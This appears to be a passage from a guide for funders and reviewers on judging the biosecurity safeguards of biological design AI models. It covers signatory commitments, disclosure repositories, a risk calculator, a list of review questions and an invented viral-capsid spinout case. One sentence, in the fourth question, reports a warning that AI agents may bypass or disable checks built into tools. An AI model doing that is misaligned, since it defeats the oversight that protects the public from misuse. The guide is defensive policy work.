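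Seven releases in the table came out after the statement and had signatories on their teams. ESM3-open, Evo 2 and ESMC have safeguards, the documents on ProGen3, E1 and Boltz-2 describe none, and RFdiffusion3 is unclear. Among releases by teams without an obvious signatory, AlphaFold 3 has a safeguard, and Protein Set Transformer has a more specific written risk assessment than several signatories' models. DeepMind's protein design model, AlphaProteo, is harder to classify. One of the company's two signatories, Vinicius Zambaldi, led the paper on it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that only selected researchers can use it but doesn't give DeepMind's reason.

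Signatories can keep their promises without adopting a safeguard, and *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk* criticised the commitments for offering many principles but few concrete actions. Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed them as a crucial first step. Scientists and policy experts who met in January 2025 tried to build on the commitments, and *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* lists the actions they recommended for researchers, policymakers and funders.

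Someone judging a developer can best use the signature as a reason to ask for documents. The statement suggests disclosing risks and mitigation strategies when publishing new software. Two people at Profluent signed it, yet the E1 paper does not discuss misuse. A funder could reasonably ask them what evaluation they did and why the paper leaves it out. The same approach may work well with academics in general. Aharony suggests that academics may resist closed models more than companies do but be more open to a culture of responsibility.

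### Two aids for a judge

Someone judging a developer can use the biosecurity statements repository that Shiying. H and ptnhean published in 2025 to see what other developers have disclosed. Its first tab summarises each tool, and a second quotes the developer's statement verbatim. The compilers intended it mainly to help developers write their own statements, so a journal editor could send it to an author who doesn't know where to begin.

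Only one of the biosecurity actions the repository records, "curation of training data", counts as a safeguard here. The version its compilers announced was a first draft, last updated in July 2025. It therefore predates ESMC and Boltz's API, and a developer may be missing from it only because they are too new.

RAND's planned calculator would estimate a model's risk from details its developer enters, but RAND emphasises that the result will not be a safety certificate. Developers could choose flattering answers, as applicants can on CEPI's form. A funder could ask for the inputs as well as the result, and have a biologist outside the team independently enter details of the same model. If the two estimates differ widely, comparing the inputs will show which assumption needs checking.

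### Questions to ask, in order

The order matters because the answer to each question affects how to interpret the next one.

1. **What could someone do with this model that they cannot already do?** Carter and Butchello's misuse scenarios give the developer something specific to respond to. If the model adds little to existing open tools, the lack of a safeguard is no great cause for concern.
2. **What will outsiders receive, and who else will distribute it?** If the answer includes weights, look for data exclusion and tests before release. If the developer only hosts the model, ask about screening, identity checks and logs.
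3. **Who looked for ways to misuse it, and what finding would have stopped the release?** A named reviewer and a clear threshold suggest a serious assessment. If no finding could have stopped the release, the assessment was probably a formality.
4. **Which safeguard is in force today, and where does it run?** The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may bypass or disable checks built into individual tools. A check on the developer's server is therefore more reassuring than one in software that the user controls. Chan and colleagues also include incident response among safeguards, so ask what happens after the system flags a user.
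5. **Who pays for the safeguard, and does any contract require or obstruct it?** A condition in a grant makes it more likely to last. A promise to customers never to inspect their sequences makes screening unlikely.
6. **What would change these answers?** A new owner, a more capable version or the end of a grant should prompt a fresh review.

### Common errors

Even a licence that bans weapons research has little effect if the developer cannot see who is using the model, though people sometimes mistake licences for safeguards.

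Missing training data can mislead in the same way. The developers of GENERator, a DNA model, left out all viral genomes, which looks like the exclusion in Evo 2. But *GENERator* (2025) explains that they wanted to train on genomes with a similar organisation, and suggests adding viral sequences together with their hosts' genomes in future work. The omission may make the model less useful for designing viruses, but it is poor evidence that the developers would give up a capability for security.

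A paper that doesn't mention safeguards is weak evidence that there are none, because they may be described in an appendix, a model card or the terms of service. Some papers include a checklist with a question about safeguards. *Purely Agent-Driven Black-Box Optimization for Biological Design* (2026) answers "not applicable", on the grounds that it releases no data or models of potential concern. That is a claim about risk that a reviewer can ask the authors to justify. If a search finds nothing, the right entry is "unknown" until the developer replies.

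A funder that relies on the sector label might skip these questions for a company because it assumes the legal department has handled them, or reject a university laboratory that has assessed its model carefully.

### An invented spinout

Suppose two scientists leave a university to found a company. Doctors use adeno-associated virus to carry gene therapy into cells, but many patients already have immunity to it. The scientists' model redesigns the virus's outer shell to escape that immunity. They publish the weights under a licence that forbids commercial use and sell a hosted version to drug companies. The training data cover only this virus, and one founder signed the 2024 commitments. A foundation is considering a grant for the next version.

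The licence protects sales, the founders chose the narrow training data to suit the task, and the signature is a promise to evaluate the model. None of the three is a safeguard, though a hurried reviewer might count them as such.

The foundation learns more by asking the questions. Carter and Butchello's example of a medium-risk model is almost the same as this one, and they rate it medium partly because it is unlikely to work on other viruses. Under their framework, only identified users with a reason to need the full model would get it, but anyone can download this one. The founders say they discussed misuse with a virologist for an hour and wrote nothing down. They don't screen requests, and their contracts require them to delete customers' sequences within a week. The next version will cover several more viruses and use new laboratory measurements, both of which could move it into the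 highest risk level.

The foundation should record that the current model has no safeguard and no documented assessment. It can expect the company to agree fairly readily to identity checks on the hosted version, because paying customers already have accounts. Persuading the company to withhold the next version's weights will be harder if free downloads bring in many of those customers.

The foundation has much more influence over the next version than over the weights already in circulation. It could pay for an outside risk assessment early in the project and hold back part of the grant until the company completes it and agrees to terms of release that match the findings. If the assessment supports only hosted access, the foundation could also help replace the income that free downloads would have generated.
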